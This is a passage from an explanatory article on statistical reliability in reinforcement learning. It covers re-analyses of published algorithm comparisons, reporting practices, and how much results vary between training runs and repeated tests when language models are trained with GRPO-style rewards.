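Finally, Patterson and colleagues kept only the best five of the 30 runs, purely to see whether this would reproduce the published curves, and the match improved. This is weak evidence that the original researchers selected their seeds, and Patterson and colleagues don't claim it. The shaded bands in these plots ran from the lowest run to the highest, so they widen as runs are added. For bell-shaped scores, the band spans about 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.1 with 30. Almost any five of the 30 runs would therefore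 have given a narrower band. Comparing the best five with random groups of five would have shown whether the match improved because the runs were the best or because there were fewer of them.

For a fairer comparison, Patterson and colleagues gave DDPG settings tuned by another group and simpler exploration noise, and they kept SAC's published settings. They trained each algorithm 30 times with the exploration phase and 30 times without it, and plotted 95% bootstrap intervals. Without the phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The phase significantly improved both algorithms, but they don't say which performed better with it.

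The result shows that the original paper understated what DDPG could do on HalfCheetah. This was not necessarily careless, since the evidence that the simpler noise can work better appeared in the same year as the SAC paper. The result covers only one task, so it doesn't show that DDPG is generally better than SAC.

### Reversed, uncertain and confirmed claims

The table groups the main claims by the outcome of re-analysis. One is CURL's lead over DER, which came from scoring CURL by its best evaluation during training.

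| Published claim | Result of the re-analysis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CURL beats DER (Atari 100k) | DER is better when both follow the same scoring rule | Reversed |
| SAC beats DDPG (HalfCheetah) | Tuned DDPG is probably better without the exploration phase | Probably reversed in that setting |
| OTR beats DER (Atari 100k) | DER may be better | Possibly reversed |
| UCB-DrAC beats PLR (Procgen) | 40 to 50% chance of winning | Uncertain, with no support for the claim |
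| M-IQN beats Rainbow, and C51 beats DQN (Atari, 200 million frames) | Intervals overlap | Uncertain |
| Most claims on the Control Suite | Ranks change when the runs are redrawn | Uncertain |
| SPR beats DER (Atari 100k) | Significant with more than 15 runs per game | Confirmed |
| Newer methods beat PPO (Procgen) | All the methods tested do | Confirmed |

None of the reversals came from extra runs alone. The scoring rule changed in CURL's case, and in the other two the researchers used new settings or their own code. DER itself came from an earlier reversal of this kind. Castro recounts that the researchers who proposed Atari 100k claimed their method, SimPLe, outperformed Rainbow, but van Hasselt and colleagues then showed that a properly tuned Rainbow (DER) was much stronger. Accurate intervals mainly change claims from "better" to "uncertain", while discovering that a ranking is wrong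 often requires tuning the baseline or reading the code.

The table doesn't give the share of published claims that are false, because nobody drew these comparisons at random from the literature.

### How researchers report results now

Few studies have counted how researchers report their results. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (2018) reviewed machine-learning papers in general and found that only 3% formally tested whether a new algorithm beat a suitable baseline and 32% gave confidence intervals. None of the papers with intervals explained or cited the method used to calculate them.

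The most recent figures for reinforcement learning concern papers from 2022. In the small count by Mathieu and colleagues mentioned earlier, 11 of 18 papers used three to five runs. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* examined 144 papers with experiments from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, of which 131 compared the performance of algorithms and 51 included experiments to explain how an algorithm works. The survey didn't count runs or intervals, but it states that few researchers have adopted the more rigorous and computationally demanding methods.

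A search found no similar count for 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on current practice comes from individual papers. These show what some researchers do, but not how common those practices are.

Conference checklists give researchers one reason to report uncertainty. The 2021 NeurIPS checklist already included a question about error bars, and Agarwal and colleagues hoped such requirements would encourage more rigorous evaluation. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, answers yes to a checklist question about error bars and statistical significance because it reports interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals, which it calls "the community accepted way" to get statistically significant results. All its experiments use five seeds. The methods Agarwal and colleagues recommended have evidently become standard for at least some researchers, but an interval doesn't make a result significant,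 and five runs give accurate intervals only when there are many tasks.

Some intervals are still too narrow for the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) describes small numbers of seeds as common and correctly distinguishes the standard deviation from the uncertainty of the mean. But it calculates its 95% intervals as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is accurate only with many runs. If scores are normally distributed, this interval contains the true mean 88% of the time with five runs and 81% with three. Student's method, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives as the simple option, avoids this error.

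*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) goes much further. It trains every version of the algorithm with the same 50 seeds and compares them using the differences between paired runs. It also estimates how often a new run would reach a later phase of the task. When all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is 92.9% to 100%. This interval describes consistency more directly than an interval for the mean does. If we count a score above 50 as success, the same method gives intervals of 72% to 100% for algorithm A, which succeeded in all ten runs, and 49% to 94% for B, which succeeded in eight.

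The same paper checks whether its conclusions depend on smoothing. Over the last 20 checkpoints, the returns of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the version and task, compared with at most 0.6 for the new method. Scoring each run by its final checkpoint alone made the DQN results more spread out, but the new method still beat the DQN version named in that check.

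### Disagreement about what to improve next

*Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* argues that better reporting won't be enough. Many highly cited papers used one, three or five runs, and it estimates that reliable intervals would require at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. Patterson and colleagues write that a researcher without the computation for enough runs on Atari should choose a smaller experiment, just as a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, accept a few runs on a large benchmark if the paper reports the uncertainty.

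Castro, who also worked on the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, questions the focus on overall scores. He compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, using the interquartile mean and five runs per game, and found that the ranking could change dramatically depending on the subset. He recommends analysing games individually to see where an improvement occurs and why.

Comparing algorithms on each game separately would reveal differences that an overall score hides, but it needs more runs, because intervals for single games are unreliable with only a few. Testing 26 games at the 5% level would also produce 1.3 false positives on average if the algorithms were identical. A pattern found in a few games is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test with new runs.

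Castro also points out that papers can use the same game names for different tasks. In games with several lives, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3, two widely used packages, end an episode by default when the player loses one life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium wait until the game is over. Castro found that this choice can greatly change DQN's score. If two papers use different defaults, their scores won't be comparable even with a hundred runs in each.

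## Run-to-run variation when language models are trained with reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models that can already write, calculate and program. The same statistical methods apply when comparing these runs, but there is much less evidence about how much they vary, because few researchers train the same language model more than once.

### How the training works, and why few researchers repeat it

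In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the language model is the policy and a program checks its answers. The model writes several answers to a question, such as a maths problem. The program gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

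Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round.

Chance affects what the model learns in each run. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts. Eight attempts have a 34% chance of including at least one success, so the model may learn from the problem in one run but not in another. As with game-playing agents, what the model learns changes the answers it generates next, and it then trains on those answers.

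Generating all those answers takes a lot of computation. In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) trained small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on about 17,000 maths problems. Their GRPO runs went through the problems twice with eight answers each time, or about 270,000 answers of up to 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that the leading published runs used a 32-billion-parameter model and dozens of GPUs for two weeks.

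### Three sources of noise

A language model's score varies for three reasons. The model draws its words at random, so it may answer the same question differently next time. The test has a limited number of questions, and a different set might have been easier or harder. Another training run would have produced a different model. Papers use "seeds" for both repeated answers and repeated training, so a result over ten seeds may come from one trained model tested ten times.

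If R training runs each give k answers to the same Q questions, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(runs)/R + σ²(questions)/Q + σ²(answers)/(R·Q·k).

This leaves out the possibility that a run is unusually good at particular questions.

| Source of noise | How to measure it | What the measurement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | test the same model again on the same questions | a claim about this model on these questions |
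| Questions | resample the questions | a claim about this model on similar questions |
| Training runs | train again with new seeds | a claim about the training method |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law of total variance to relate the noise from answers to the noise from questions. For one model with average accuracy p that gives one answer to each of Q questions, the two variances add up to p(1 − p)/Q. Both variances can be calculated for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model that Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested repeatedly in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). It averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, a maths competition with 30 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between tests.

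The formula gives a total standard error of 8.26 points. Answer noise accounts for 4.8 points, so the choice of questions accounts for √(8.26² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points. Averaging ten tests reduces the answer noise to 1.5 points but does not reduce the question noise. Some of the question noise cancels when two models answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

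Neither kind of repetition is a substitute for training the model again. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains models with random rewards, counts each training seed as one replication and notes that 200 test questions are not 200 independent training seeds. Some of its comparisons use 32 seeds, an exceptionally large number for language models. Extra tests also save few training runs if most of the variation comes from training. For his grid-world experiment, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that re-testing every run three times would reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36.

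### Published gains under repeated testing

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine published models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the text, but most of the values in their main table for the small benchmarks, AIME and AMC, are between 2 and 9. One question is worth 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23.

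They also found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24 when they tested one model on five computer clusters. Some of that range is probably due to random variation in the model's answers. Even if the hardware had no effect, the highest and lowest of five averages, each taken over ten tests, would typically differ by 3 to 6 points.

They then retested published models under standard conditions, with ten answer seeds on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. The table shows average accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. The first four models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, and the other two from 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

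| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but these disappeared in the retest. Among the models built on R1-Distill, Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR. Gains over the Qwen2.5 base models were larger and mostly held up, though several did not carry over to AIME'25.

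They are too pessimistic when they conclude from their opening figure that recent methods do not significantly outperform R1-Distill. The figure shows that the improvements fall within the range of R1-Distill's individual test scores, but that range shows the spread of single scores, not the uncertainty of an average over ten tests. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME'24 has a standard error of 2.3 points from answer noise, so luck in the answers is unlikely to explain it. The lead could still come from the choice of 30 questions, particularly since it was only 1.7 points on AIME'25.

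Each row of the table also describes one trained model. The retest is good evidence that the released Open-RS1 is no better than the model it started from, but it can't show what the same training method would produce in another run.

### Runs that differed more than the rewards

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) repeated the training. They trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a 30% bonus for a correct decision if cutting the model's written reasoning short would have changed it. The bonus was meant to make the model's decisions depend more on its reasoning.

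To measure this dependence, they either kept only the first half of the reasoning or replaced the second half with neutral filler of the same length. The dependence gap is the share of decisions that changed with filler minus the share that changed with only the first half. Before reinforcement learning, 40.3% changed with filler and 27.7% with only the first half, a gap of 12.6 points. The table gives the gap after training, in points.

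| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 | 9.1 |
| Correctness and bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 | 2.4 |

The three correctness-only runs span 18 points, while the two means differ by less than 6. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.4. A researcher with one run of each would have seen one of nine possible pairings. The bonus is ahead in six of them, behind in two and tied in one.

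Yet every run looked conclusive by itself. McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no outcomes, gave p = 0.0015 for the run with a gap of −7.0 and an even smaller p for the run with +11.0. These tests use the evaluation questions as the sample, so they show only that each trained model has a nonzero gap. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that comparisons of rewards should treat the training run as the experimental unit.

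Their p-values also imply a standard error of about 2 points for each gap, which is a rough measure of the test noise. That is far below the 9.1 points between the correctness-only runs, so those models really differed. The 2.4 points between the runs with the bonus could be mostly test noise. The bonus may have made this behaviour more consistent, but three runs of each reward are too few to establish that. If the true spreads were equal and the gaps followed a bell curve, the standard deviations would differ this much about 13% of the time.

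### Studies in which repeated runs agreed

In other studies, repeating the training gave similar results. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming-contest problems. Their rewards varied in strictness, from requiring a program to pass only tests with small inputs to requiring it to pass every test, including those with large inputs that slow programs fail.

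The larger model ended up solving nearly the same share of hard problems under every reward. The rewards mainly changed how programs failed. Looser rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, while stricter rewards led to more wrong answers on problems near the limit of the model's ability. This trade-off held across seeds at both model sizes.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a new method, VEPO, using the same three training seeds for both. Each score is an average over six maths benchmarks, with 32 answers per question. The standard deviations were between 0.40 and 0.60 points. On the three seeds, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. A paired t-test gives p of about 0.002 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger one.

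Neither result could be significant under a permutation test that flips the signs of the differences, like the one in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Three pairs have only eight patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six pairs. The t-test can give a much smaller p-value because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed.

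VEPO's leads varied less than the scores did, which suggests that pairing seeds helped. For the smaller model, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.98 between the two methods' scores, whereas repeated DER runs had a near-zero correlation. But three unrelated pairs of scores would produce a correlation that high about 6% of the time.

Even when runs vary little, a small gain may be due to chance. *QLPO* (2026) tested a method for shortening answers and found standard deviations in accuracy of 0.4 to 0.7 points over three seeds. QLPO's accuracy was only 0.3 and 0.4 points higher than GRPO's on the two models, which could easily be chance. But it shortened answers by 27% and 49%, well beyond the variation between runs.

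*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports three runs of a method called ReMind, which averaged 64.16, 64.16 and 64.21 over eight benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.03. The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because two changes between the first and second runs nearly cancelled: the average of the four maths benchmarks rose by 0.45 points and that of the four general ones fell by 0.44. ReMind scored nearly 4 points higher than the GRPO baseline, but that comparison uses a single GRPO run, so the baseline's variation between runs is unknown.

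*AdaC-GRPO* (2026) has a similar gap in its evidence because it repeats runs of AdaC-GRPO and GRPO but not of a rival method, AdaRFT. Three runs of AdaC-GRPO on visual Sudoku puzzles scored 58.6%, 57.9% and 58.1%. On one group of puzzles, the runs differed by at most 1.2 points, compared with a claimed improvement of 17.6 points over AdaRFT. It would still be hard to attribute such a large advantage to the seed unless AdaRFT sometimes fails badly.

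Counting each benchmark separately can make agreement between runs look like stronger evidence than it is. Chen and Pang report that their method improved all 24 three-seed averages in their main comparison. These averages come from only four separate training comparisons, each evaluated on three benchmarks with two metrics. If the method had no effect, all four comparisons would favour it one time in 16, whereas 24 independent comparisons would almost never all favour it.

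### What could explain the difference

Larger models varied slightly less in *The Illusion of Diversity* and in *QLPO*, but size can't be the main explanation, because Mendi and Bent's model had 8 billion parameters. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained an even larger model, a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters, to reason in Greek. They used supervised learning from examples rather than reinforcement learning. Three runs that differed only in their seed varied a great deal, scoring 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

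The amount of testing more clearly affects how much scores vary. A single test of R1-Distill on AIME'24 has 4.8 points of answer noise. With 32 answers per question, this falls to about 0.85 points, and it contributes only 0.14 points to the noise in an average over six benchmarks. Averaging over benchmarks can also cancel real differences between runs, if one run is better on some benchmarks and worse on others. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) repeated three configurations with a second seed. Scores differed from the midpoint of the two seeds by up to 0.8 points on one benchmark, but by only 0.1 points on an average over several others.

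Run-to-run variation may depend most on which quantity is measured. Reinforcement learning pushes every run towards correct answers, but behaviour that the reward ignores can drift. This would explain why the dependence gap varied so much when Mendi and Bent rewarded only correctness. The GRPO runs in *QLPO* also fit this explanation, since the standard deviation of answer length was about 12% of its mean, compared with 1 to 2% for accuracy. However, the relative variation in length was no smaller with QLPO, which is designed to control length.

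In the Greek experiment, accuracy varied between runs, while the language of the reasoning hardly changed. Formatting probably explains much of the low score in one run, where the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs.

Longer training could also increase variation by giving runs more time to diverge, but none of these studies repeated runs at different training lengths. Language models probably vary less between runs than game-playing agents do, because all the runs in a comparison usually start from the same trained weights, while most game-playing agents start from random ones.

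### From 99 runs to three

The standard deviation between runs largely determines whether repeated training is affordable. The sample-size formula given earlier yields the following numbers of runs per condition at 80% power and a 5% significance level.

| True gain | Standard deviation 5 points | Standard deviation 1 point | Standard deviation 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 1 | 1 |
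| 3 points | 44 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 points | 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 point | 393 | 16 | 4 |

Reducing the standard deviation by a factor of ten reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 100. The formula underestimates that number when it gives only a few runs. For a 2-point gain with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three runs of each would be enough in practice. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting the same gain would take 198 runs in total, or more than seven years if each run took two weeks and they were done one after another.

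The figures of 16, 44 and 99 come from Verma's book, one practitioner's account of experiments on one or a few GPUs. The arithmetic is right, but there is little evidence for the standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Verma describes it as measured, yet the chapter doesn't list the runs behind it. In the studies above, standard deviations of average accuracy after reinforcement learning were mostly 1 point or less, so 99 runs shouldn't be a general requirement.

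Verma also warns against using the wrong standard deviation in the formula. R1-Distill's standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME'24 would give almost the same answers as 5 points, but it measures variation across repeated tests of one model. The formula would therefore give the number of times to test two models, not the number of times to train them.

A researcher can also reduce the variation instead of adding runs. Verma reports that training with weights stored in 4-bit precision had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which lowered the number of runs needed in one case from 56 to about 7. This result needs confirmation, because if each standard deviation came from only three runs, chance alone would produce a threefold difference in either direction 20% of the time.

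### How far to trust three runs

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured value. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points across their three Greek runs and calculated an interval of 2.3 to 27.7. A measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value of 3.1. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take about 39 runs per condition instead of three.

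Combining several small studies is more informative than relying on one. *The Illusion of Diversity* and *QLPO* together report eight standard deviations, each calculated from three seeds and all from 0.4 to 0.7 points. If they share one true value and the runs are independent, combining them gives an estimate of 0.52 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.8. The interval is probably too narrow, because methods in the same study may have used the same seeds. Still, these results make a standard deviation of 5 points very unlikely for such averages, as long as the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

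Occasional failed runs would break that assumption. If 5% of runs failed, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing no failures in the 24 runs from those two studies. In the Greek experiment, a single run that scored 68.7% raised the standard deviation from 0.14 points to 4.4.
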